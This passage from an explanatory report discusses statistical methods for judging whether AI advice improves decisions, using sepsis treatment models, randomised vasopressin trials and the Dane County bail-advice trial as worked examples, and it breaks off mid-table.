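In the example, the risk without the drug is 32.5/11.25 = 2.89 times the risk with it, so the E-value is 5.2. A factor missing from the records could make a useless drug look this good if that factor were 5.2 times as common among the patients who didn't get the drug and multiplied the risk of a bad outcome by 5.2.

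A benefit with a large E-value can still be much smaller than it appears. The E-value measures how strong confounding would have to be to erase the benefit entirely, but a hospital may also care whether the benefit is a third of its apparent size. Severe illness was three times as common among the patients who didn't get the drug, and it multiplied the risk by up to six. By VanderWeele and Ding's formula, a factor with those strengths can inflate a risk ratio by at most (3 × 6)/(3 + 6 − 1) = 2.25. The true ratio must then be at least 2.89/2.25 = 1.28, and in fact it is 25/17.5 = 1.43. Severity therefore accounts for most of the apparent effect, but not all of it.

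### The AI Clinician

The example has one decision per patient, but intensive care involves many. Researchers have tried to improve these sequences of decisions with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. In medicine, the software usually learns from old records, because letting it experiment on patients would be dangerous.

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, revising them every four hours. According to *OVISS*, a review on the critical care research website The Bottom Line, Komorowski's team concluded that the system's choices were on average better than those of human clinicians. The team also reported that deaths were lowest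 among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

The finding about matching doses compares followed and unfollowed advice, so it has the same problems as any such comparison. For example, a collapsing patient may need unusually large doses, which are likely to be far from the recommendation, and may die regardless of treatment.

The conclusion that the AI's choices were better came from off-policy evaluation, where overlap is the main difficulty. The weight for a patient's whole stay is the product of the weights for each decision, so it can become very large or fall to zero. Suppose a doctor has an 80% chance of agreeing with the AI at each four-hour step. Over three days, or 18 steps, the chance of agreeing every time is 0.8^18, about 1.8%. Of 10,000 patients, only about 180 would have received the full course of treatment the AI recommended.

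Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised this objection in a 2019 commentary, also in Nature Medicine. They urged readers of such studies to ask how much data the estimate rests on, rather than be impressed by the number of patients in the database. They also urged readers to check whether the AI had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions and whether it would behave as intended with new patients.

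### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's stay into one-hour blocks, and in each block the model could recommend starting the drug or not. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

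The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The model would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate that this rule would earn an average reward 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours in which clinicians acted as the rule recommended with hours in which they did not, using propensity weights to adjust for the patient's recorded condition. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians acted as recommended (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

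The team also tested for an effect where there should be none, on whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks, and found none. Other checks were less reassuring. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. When they added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics for one group of patients, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval that just included 1, meaning no effect.

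The rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the 10,217 patients, but only 3,186 received it, so at least 5,698 never got the drug the rule would have given them. Clinicians did give vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients the rule would have treated, but they started it at the hour the rule recommended in only 14% of them. The Bottom Line's reviewer points out that such sparse overlap produces large, unstable weights. The team capped the weights, which can introduce bias, and the reviewer wanted to know how many they had capped.

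The model's reward was one point for each hour a patient survived, minus 20 if the patient died, with further points for improvements such as lower norepinephrine doses. The Bottom Line calculates that, without those further points, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44. So a higher average reward doesn't necessarily mean that more patients lived.

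Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC'S of AI* that the records did not capture the choice of antibiotics or whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics promptly, and its patients could do better because of the antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention in general.

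The study's E-value was 1.46, so an unmeasured factor linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole benefit. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the E-value is about 1.27. Antibiotics and infection control could plausibly have links that strong. Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence suggests, since randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found only about a 5% lower risk of death, with a confidence interval that included no effect. They also criticise the simple rules that the model beat. One rule waited until the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7, well above the 0.25 to 0.5 at which, according to guidelines, some clinicians add vasopressin.

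### What a randomised trial found

Other studies besides OVISS favoured early vasopressin. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes one that used propensity weighting and found 31% lower odds of death when doctors started the drug within six hours. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* reports that observational studies, which don't assign treatment at random, linked early use to lower mortality and shorter stays in intensive care.

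A large randomised trial called VASSPR has since tested earlier against later use of vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two policies, starting with one chosen at random. The hospitals recommended adding vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or similar drugs reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute under one policy, and 0.4 under the other. Doctors could depart from either policy if they thought a patient needed something else.

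The trial enrolled 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). The trial was large enough that it could not easily have missed a benefit. Peltan and colleagues had calculated that 2,050 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%, and they enrolled almost twice as many.

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. The rule uses a patient's organ failure, blood tests and time since the onset of shock as well as the norepinephrine dose, and it might pick out patients who benefit from early vasopressin even if the average patient doesn't. But its most noticeable advice was to start the drug earlier and in far more patients, and the trial gives little reason to expect that doing this generally would save lives. The trial also casts doubt on the observational studies, which pointed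 to a benefit even after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The OVISS team plans to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*. If the hospitals show its advice for every patient, they will face the same problems of overlap and missing factors. Showing it for a random half of patients would give them a comparison that doesn't depend on what the records leave out.

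## Withholding advice at random to compare people, AI and both

If chance decides whether people see an AI's advice on a case, the cases with and without advice will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Ben-Michael and colleagues base their method on this randomised display. The AI computes advice for every case, people see it in a random share of cases, such as half, and a person always makes the final decision.

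The design suits courts and hospitals, where the law may require a human decision. Unlike weighting and outcome modelling, it doesn't depend on complete records. The comparison still works if a judge overrides the advice because of something an arrestee said in court that no record mentions.

### What the design assumes

The method needs random assignment, so that whether the advice appears is unrelated to how the case would have turned out. It also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of coming with the advice and some chance of coming without it. If a hospital always shows the advice for children, the trial can't measure the effect of showing it in their cases. Whoever runs the trial can guarantee both conditions.

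The method also assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. Suppose an AI recommends a drug and the doctor decides not to give it, but is worried enough by the recommendation to ask a nurse to check on the patient every hour. The nurse spots a problem early and the patient recovers. The ledger entry is "no drug", the same as for a doctor who never saw the advice, even though seeing the advice changed the outcome. Recording the extra checks as part of the decision would help, but the analyst would then have more than two options to compare.

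Randomisation can't guarantee this last assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the design of their Dane County bail trial guarantees all the assumptions, but that seems too strong. Judges there could attach conditions to a release, such as monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. Defence lawyers also received the advice, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), so a lawyer could have warned a client about a high risk score.

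### Measuring the difference between two unknown error rates

A judge's weighted error R is the share of false negatives plus ℓ times the share of false positives. Because of selective labels, the records show the false negatives but not the false positives, so nobody can calculate R.

Suppose a trial has 2,000 arrestees and shows the judge the AI's advice for a random 1,000 of them.

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
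|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a crime | 140 | 110 |
| Released, committed no crime | 560 | 550 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 340 |

The first row gives the false negatives, which fall from 14% to 11%. The false positives can't be counted directly because they are among the 300 and 340 people given cash bail. But because the groups are random, about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. If that number is 700, the judge wrongly set bail for 700 − 560 = 140 people without the advice and 700 − 550 = 150 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 240 and 250. Whatever the number is, showing the advice adds 10 false positives per 1,000 cases.

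A true negative (TN) is the release of someone who then commits no crime. Writing FN for the share of false negatives, the general formula is

R(human-with-AI) − R(human-alone) = [FN(with) − FN(alone)] − ℓ × [TN(with) − TN(alone)]

Every term on the right can be counted. In the example, the difference is (11% − 14%) − ℓ × (55% − 56%), or −3 + ℓ percentage points. If the two errors count equally (ℓ = 1), showing the advice prevents two errors per 100 cases. If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative (ℓ = 3), showing the advice makes no net difference, and at higher values of ℓ it does harm.

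If both kinds of error count equally, the judge's total error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44% without the advice and from 12% to 42% with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the rate with the advice is always two points lower than the rate without it.

An analyst can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Each released person who commits a crime scores 1, each released person who doesn't scores −ℓ, and everyone given cash bail scores 0. The answer is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

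This way of counting errors is limited because it depends only on what would have happened without the intervention. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime after an unconditional release, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. In medicine, prescribing a useless drug would count as correct for every patient who was going to get worse. A ledger should therefore also compare the two groups' actual outcomes, such as how many people committed crimes or died.

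### Why the AI alone gets only a range

Comparing the AI alone with the judge is harder, because nobody in the trial carries out the advice regardless of what the judge thinks. When the two agree, they make the same errors, so those cases cancel out and the comparison depends on the cases where they disagree.

Suppose, among the 1,000 cases without the advice, the judge releases 100 people for whom the AI recommends bail, and 30 of them commit crimes. The AI would have avoided those 30 false negatives but made 70 false positives, a net increase of 40 errors. The judge also sets bail for 50 people whom the AI would have released. On those cases, the AI would have made 50 more errors than the judge if all 50 people would have committed crimes, and 50 fewer if none would have. Always following the AI would therefore have led to between 10 fewer and 90 more errors than the judge made.

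With data from this group alone, the width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) × (share of cases where the AI advises release and the judge sets bail)

which is 2 × 5%, or 10 percentage points. The range narrows as the judge agrees more with the AI. If the judge had set bail against the AI's advice for only 10 people, the AI would have made between 30 and 50 more errors, and the judge would clearly have done better. Disagreements in the other direction don't widen the range, because the judge's releases reveal what happened.

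The second group can narrow the range further, because a judge who sees the advice may release some people who would otherwise have got bail. Their behaviour shows how similar people behave when released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the same reasoning to show that some results are impossible if the assumptions hold. Suppose the AI advises release for 600 people in each group. Without the advice, the judge sets bail for 20 of them, and 60 of those released commit crimes. With the advice, 100 of those released commit crimes. At most 20 of the 40 extra offenders could be people for whom the judge would otherwise have set bail. Unless the gap is due to chance, either the randomisation failed or the advice changed people's behaviour directly. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumptions hold, since it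 would miss smaller violations.

An analyst can also use the trial to score an AI that had no part in it. The calculation needs only the inputs, the judge's decisions, the outcomes and what the other AI would have advised in each case. A hospital that ran a trial last year could test this year's model on the same records. But it would need another trial to learn how doctors would respond to the new model's advice, which might be more persuasive or easier to misread.

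### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County's tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age, charges and criminal history to score an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policies to recommend cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without a deposit). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county made the assessment available in a random half of hearings.

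Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and published their latest results in 2025. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations.

| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the advice: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Without the advice: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
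| With the advice: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| With the advice: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Showing the judge the tool's advice cut disagreements between them from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. With or without the advice, the tool's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the advice and 25.6% with it, so the advice seems to have changed who was given cash bail more than how many people were.

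Seeing the advice did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* estimates that, for new crimes, showing the advice raised the error rate by 4.2 percentage points when false negatives and false positives count equally (standard error 3.6, 95% confidence interval −2.8 to 11.2). False negatives rose by 1.8 points and false positives by 2.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the error rate as "unchanged", but the interval is consistent with anything from a small benefit to a considerable harm.

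The tool alone did worse than the judge deciding without advice. Always following it would have produced between 6.7 and 12.7 more false positives per 100 cases, and between 4.0 fewer and 2.0 more false negatives. Adding the two gives between 2.7 and 14.7 more errors per 100 cases, before allowing for sampling error.

With that allowance, the judge was clearly better only if a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. The tool was not clearly better at any weight the team tried, from 0.01 to 100. Compared with the judge who saw the advice, the tool made between 1.6 fewer and 10.4 more errors in total per 100 cases.

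The team then scored Llama3, an open language model from Meta. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it 12 facts about each arrestee and asked for a decision with reasons. Llama3 was also harsher than the judge. It would have set bail unnecessarily in substantially more cases, with no significant difference in false negatives. The judge had an advantage because a hearing can reveal more than those 12 facts. Llama3 is now an old model, but researchers could use the same records to score a newer one.

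They also tested the simple rule of never setting cash bail. It did better than the judge if a false positive counted at least roughly twice as much as a false negative. For someone who considers unnecessary bail that harmful, the judge was better than the tool, but releasing everyone on a signature bond was better still. Comparing only the tool and the judge would not have shown this.

Advice that doesn't help on average could still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a rule on when to show it. The best one they found showed it only for people with a violence warning and relatively high scores for the other two risks, and would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

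The complete trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the advice moved decisions modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the advice was available and 58% when it was not. But the advice did not significantly change the share of all arrestees who committed a new crime, which was 28% with the advice available and 27% without it. It also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

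Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The tool may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast of who would commit a crime could have prevented few crimes, because cash bail would rarely have stopped those people.

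### Whether to randomise by case, person or site

Dane County randomised the advice by case number. Randomising by case gives the most precise comparison for a given number of cases, and each judge decides some cases with the advice and some without, so differences between judges don't distort the result.

The drawback is contamination, where advice in one case affects decisions in another. A judge who often sees the tool give high scores to people with a certain kind of record may start to treat that record as a warning sign in every case. Human-alone decisions then become more like human-with-AI decisions, and the trial understates the effect of showing the advice, whether that effect is good or bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make contamination less likely, and they cite an earlier analysis that found evidence consistent with none. Still, leaving out repeat arrests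 can't prevent a judge from learning general lessons from the tool.

People whose advice is withheld can also get advice elsewhere. If a doctor in that group asks a chatbot about the patient, the doctor is no longer deciding alone, so the ledger should record any other AI the doctor consulted.

Randomising by decision-maker avoids some of these problems, because each doctor either always sees the advice or never does. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), researchers have not yet widely applied this design to human decisions with algorithms, although there are some exceptions in healthcare. One reason for caution is that it needs many more cases. Cases decided by the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. For n cases, with m per doctor, the effective number is

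n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how similar one doctor's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If 20 doctors see 100 patients each and ρ is 0.05, the 2,000 cases are worth only about 336 independent ones.

Randomising by patient is a good compromise if the main worry is that patients return and doctors remember the earlier advice. If colleagues discuss cases or share patients, the trial may need to randomise whole wards or hospitals. If there are only a few sites, each can switch between showing and withholding the advice, as the hospitals in the VASSPR trial switched between vasopressin policies every month. Some contamination remains, though, because staff may remember what they learned in the months with advice.

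The design can also affect how people treat the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* criticises earlier work for treating a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm as fixed, when it may depend on the experiment's setup. For instance, a judge who gets advice in nine cases out of ten might rely on it more than one who gets it in half. A trial that withholds half the advice may not show exactly what would happen if everyone always saw it.

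### How much to withhold, and when not to

Splitting the cases equally gives the most precise answer for a given number of cases, but a trial can still need many. Using the variation in the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the error rate but only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change. By their formula, a trial would need about 7,700 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point change.

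Withholding the advice in only a tenth of cases would require about 21,400 cases for the same precision, about 2.8 times as many, but only about 2,140 people would go without the advice, instead of 3,850. This is reasonable for a busy hospital that expects the advice to help and can wait longer for results. If the advice might well be harmful, it makes more sense to show it in a small share of cases first.

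Withholding advice is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps. In Dane County, people whose judges did not see the advice fared about as well as those whose judges did. Withholding is much harder to defend when there is good evidence that a warning prevents serious harm and staff can't get the information any other way. A hospital shouldn't randomly hide an alert that a patient once nearly died from the drug a doctor has just ordered. It can show every alert of this kind and randomise the rest, but the trial will then provide no estimate for the alerts that were always shown.

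If an organisation can't introduce the AI everywhere at once, it can draw lots for which wards or offices get it first. That way, nobody loses advice they would otherwise have had. Showing untested advice is risky too, so an independent committee should monitor both groups and, under rules it sets in advance, stop the trial if either does much worse. People affected by the decisions should generally know about the trial. According to Clark-Bernhardt, Dane County told defendants about its study while they were in custody.

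An organisation also has to decide when to stop withholding. Dane County planned to provide the assessment in every eligible case from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report found no benefit. If the county had continued to withhold the assessment in one case out of ten, it would have kept a record of how judges decide without it, and could have noticed if the advice later began to help or do harm.

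## Crediting outcomes when advice is only partly followed

A trial that randomizes who sees advice measures the effect of showing it, whether or not people follow it. A hospital may also want to know the effect of following it. That is harder to measure because only seeing the advice is randomized. People choose whether to follow it, and some would have done the same thing without seeing it.

Suppose an AI system recommends a drug for 2,000 patients. In a trial, doctors see the advice for 1,000 of these patients but not for the other 1,000.

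| | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 600 patients, 36 bad outcomes (6%) | 350 patients, 14 bad outcomes (4%) |
| Got no drug | 400 patients, 64 bad outcomes (16%) | 650 patients, 96 bad outcomes (14.8%) |
| All | 1,000 patients, 100 bad outcomes (10%) | 1,000 patients, 110 bad outcomes (11%) |

### Four estimates from one trial

An analyst could use these figures to estimate the benefit in four ways.

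| Estimate | Question it answers | Fewer bad outcomes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat effect | Does showing the advice help? | 1 |
| As-treated | Did patients who got the drug do better than those who did not? | 10 |
| Per-protocol | Did patients who got the drug after the advice do better than those who got neither? | 8.8 |
| Complier effect | Does the drug help where seeing the advice changed the decision? | 4 |

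The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the trial's two groups, 10% and 11%. The comparison is fair because the groups were assigned at random. The effect is small partly because the advice changed few decisions.

The as-treated estimate compares everyone who got the drug (5.3% bad outcomes) with everyone who did not (15.2%), regardless of column. A hospital that shows the advice to all its doctors can make only this kind of comparison, within the "shown" column, where the gap is also 10 points. Random assignment of the advice doesn't protect this comparison from confounding, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out.

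A per-protocol analysis drops everyone who departed from the assigned treatment. Here, it would drop the 400 patients whose doctors rejected the advice and the 350 who got the drug without it. The remaining patients are no longer comparable. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) reports that critics think the method estimates no meaningful causal effect. The method is especially odd for a trial of advice, since a doctor who prescribes the drug without seeing the advice hasn't broken any rule.

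The complier effect comes from Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, and the two economists developed it further with the statistician Donald Rubin in 1996. In the example, 35% of patients get the drug even without the advice, and 40% don't get it even with the advice. The other 25% are the compliers, who get the drug only if their doctor sees the advice. If the advice makes no difference to anyone else, the whole 1-point benefit must come from this quarter of the patients:

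Complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share who get the drug with the advice − share who get it without)

= 1 ÷ (0.60 − 0.35) = 4 points

The table also shows how the compliers fared. The 350 patients who got the drug without the advice had 14 bad outcomes. The "shown" column should contain about 350 similar patients, so about 22 of its 36 bad outcomes on the drug occurred among the 250 compliers, a rate of 8.8%. By the same reasoning, compliers without the drug had 96 − 64 = 32 bad outcomes, or 12.8%. The as-treated gap is much larger than the gap among compliers because patients who would get the drug with or without the advice had a risk of only 4%, while those who would never get it had a risk of 16%.

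With 2,000 patients, a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 3.7 points. Dividing by 0.25 makes the interval four times as wide, so the interval for the complier effect runs from about −7 to 15 points. A trial would need about 29,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point effect. The problem is milder when most people comply. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example with 80% compliers, where dividing by 0.8 raises the effect only from 40 to 50.

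None of the four estimates shows what would happen if doctors always followed the advice. In the "shown" column, 36 of the 600 patients who got the drug had bad outcomes. If the other 400 had also got it, anywhere from none to all of them might have had bad outcomes, so the overall rate could be between 3.6% and 43.6%. The "withheld" column can't narrow this range because it has no information on how the drug would affect patients whose doctors would refuse it with or without the advice.

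### Prompt responders to a sepsis alert

A 2022 study of an AI sepsis alert by Roy Adams and colleagues used an as-treated comparison. The alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), uses machine learning to warn hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, but not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

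Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that a doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend to be quick both to confirm the alert and to treat the patient. The alert would then get credit for care that was already under way.

To show how this could happen, Nemati and colleagues took records from more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems and invented a useless alert that went off at random times. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. The researchers assigned 60% of the patients with a lactate result above a low threshold to a "prompt" group, and everyone else to a comparison group. In one health system, 3.3% of the "prompt" group died, compared with 6.4% of the others. In the other, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether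 the patient had a lactate result.

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that real doctors would not respond to a random alert in this way. In their data, 73.6% of patients with prompt confirmation already had a lactate order, compared with 64.6% of the rest, a much smaller difference than in the simulation. After they adjusted for earlier orders of lactate tests, blood cultures and fluids, how busy the unit was, and the time of day, the difference in deaths shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

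The reply shows that the simulation was exaggerated, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how strongly a doctor suspected sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, after feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before it raised an alert. This adds to the worry because doctors may well have noticed the same sign. Both sides also had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the startup Healcisio, and Saria was affiliated with Bayesian Health.

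*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a randomised trial of a different sepsis alert, in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. The alert therefore seems to have led to prompt antibiotics for about 8 more patients in 100, while about 60 would have got them promptly anyway. If TREWS had a similar effect, most of the prompt care that followed its alerts would have been prompt without them.

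Sepsis alerts may still save lives. Across 18 studies, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Critical Care Reviews describes a more direct test, a randomised trial called SCREEN that compared visible and hidden alerts on wards in five hospitals.

### Hard cases for the complier effect

The complier effect, like the analysis of the bail trial, depends on the assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the recorded decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) note in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that this assumption fails if advice also changes people's effort or timing.

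In the example, showing the advice prevented 10 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. Suppose 8 of those 10 were prevented among patients whose doctors declined the drug but checked on them more often. The drug then prevented only 2 bad outcomes among the 250 compliers, a benefit of 0.8 percentage points, but the formula would still give 4. The intention-to-treat effect would be correct, because it includes every benefit of showing the advice. But a hospital that relied on the complier effect might pressure doctors to prescribe the drug, when most of the benefit came from the extra checks.

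The formula also assumes that the advice never leads anyone to do the opposite. Suppose it persuades doctors to give the drug to 300 more patients, but some doctors distrust the AI and withhold the drug from 50 patients who would otherwise have got it. The net increase is still 250. If the drug cuts the risk by 5 points for the 300 and by 30 points for the 50, the advice prevents 15 bad outcomes and causes 15. The intention-to-treat effect and the formula's estimate of the complier effect are both zero, even though the drug helps both groups.

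Imbens and Angrist's monotonicity condition rules this out. It probably fails in their example of two officials who admit people to a social programme at different rates. Comparing the officials would reveal the programme's effect only if the more lenient one would admit everyone the stricter one would, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. A ledger that compares strict and lenient judges can have the same problem. Huber and Mellace (2012) prove in *Relaxing monotonicity in the identification of local average treatment effects* that a weaker condition can be enough.

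Even if every assumption holds, the complier effect covers only a quarter of the patients in the example. The drug might do more for the 40% whose doctors refused it, or it might harm them, which could be why the doctors refused. Economists usually call the complier effect the "local average treatment effect". *Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes one of its critics, the economist Angus Deaton, who could see little meaning in it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl suspected that researchers had turned to the complier effect because they could measure it. *Instrumental Variables* replies that the complier effect is a second-best answer, but that compliers are the only group whose average effect such a trial can credibly estimate.

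That defence of the complier effect is fair as long as nobody presents the result as the effect on everyone. The compliers are hard to identify, because a patient who got the drug after the advice might have got it anyway. A different display, such as a louder alert, would persuade different doctors and so produce different compliers. An audit should therefore report the intention-to-treat effect first, then the complier effect alongside the share of compliers and the bounds on the effect of always following the advice.

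### Advice with several parts or steps

Suppose an AI advises stopping drug A today and starting drug B tomorrow. Patients who stay on A have a 10% risk of a bad outcome, and those who complete the switch have an 8% risk. Those who stop A and never start B have a 25% risk, because they are on neither drug. If fewer than about 88% of the doctors who stop A go on to start B, patients would do better on average if everyone ignored the advice.

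Suppose an AI advises stopping drug A and starting drug B. A ledger that scores adherence as the share of steps completed would give 50% both to a doctor who only stops A and to one who only starts B. But the first doctor's patient would be taking neither drug, while the second's would be taking both. The ledger should record each step separately so that an analyst can see which treatment the patient got.

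Partial adherence can also badly distort the complier effect. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, showing the advice leads doctors to complete the switch for 150 and only stop A for another 100. The complete switches prevent 3 bad outcomes and the incomplete ones cause 15, a net increase of 12. If only a complete switch counts as following the advice, the formula divides 12 by 150 and gives an 8-point increase in risk from switching, when switching actually lowers the risk by 2 points. The intention-to-treat effect correctly shows that the advice does harm as doctors currently use it. The component records show why, and placing both orders at once may solve the problem.

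Clinicians evaluated 53% of 31,591 TREWS alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Because the response rate depends heavily on the cut-off, the ledger should record the delay as well as whether the response met the deadline. A deadline can also distort the comparison of outcomes. Patients who die before anyone can act may count as cases where staff didn't follow the advice, as in the study of the vasopressin protocol. Comparing only patients still alive at the deadline avoids this, but it leaves out any early deaths that a faster response might have prevented.

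The ledger should link entries for the same patient, because declining early advice can change what the AI recommends later. Suppose the AI recommends a drug on Monday and the doctor declines. By Wednesday the patient is worse, so the AI recommends intensive care. The doctor agrees, but the patient dies on Friday. Separate entries would show one override and one followed recommendation that ended in death, even though the patient might never have needed intensive care if the doctor had given the drug on Monday. Linking the entries lets an analyst ask whether following the AI from Monday would have saved the patient, and whether intensive care was the right choice by Wednesday.

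The patient's condition on Wednesday influenced the decision about intensive care, so the analyst needs to account for it. But that condition was partly a result of Monday's decision, so treating it as a fixed characteristic could hide some of the drug's benefit. Weighting each decision separately, as in off-policy evaluation, can solve this, although it has the same lack of overlap as the AI Clinician.

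### Designing advice for people who won't always follow it

Developers usually look for the best action and assume that people will take it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead look for the advice that produces the best results when people follow it only some of the time. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise falls back on usual practice:

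What people do = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

In one example, the AI recommends a new treatment that is slightly better than the usual one, as long as the doctor also follows the next recommendation. A doctor who instead falls back on old habits at the next step does badly, because those habits developed without the new treatment. With illustrative values, usual practice scores 0.50 and perfect adherence scores 0.55, but following each step half the time scores only 0.275. The advice beats usual practice only if doctors follow it more than 95% of the time.

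Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any level of partial adherence, ignoring it can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Their method finds the best advice for a given adherence level θ, and it can't do worse than usual practice because it can always recommend usual practice. They also give an example where partly following the advice beats both following it fully and keeping to usual practice, which can happen when neither is optimal.

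A ledger can supply an estimate of θ, preferably a separate one for each step. But the basic model treats departures from the advice as random, while doctors often have reasons for them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers sometimes used smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended because it did not account for items that could fold or compress. When the researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule the algorithm, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

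McLaughlin and Spiess tested a related idea in an online game where 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm was given only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information, used perfectly, would give the right answer 76% of the time.

The "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. The "complementary" one ignored engineering applicants, who were always good, because participants already knew to hire them. The two algorithms' recommendations differed for only one of the five personality types.

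| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
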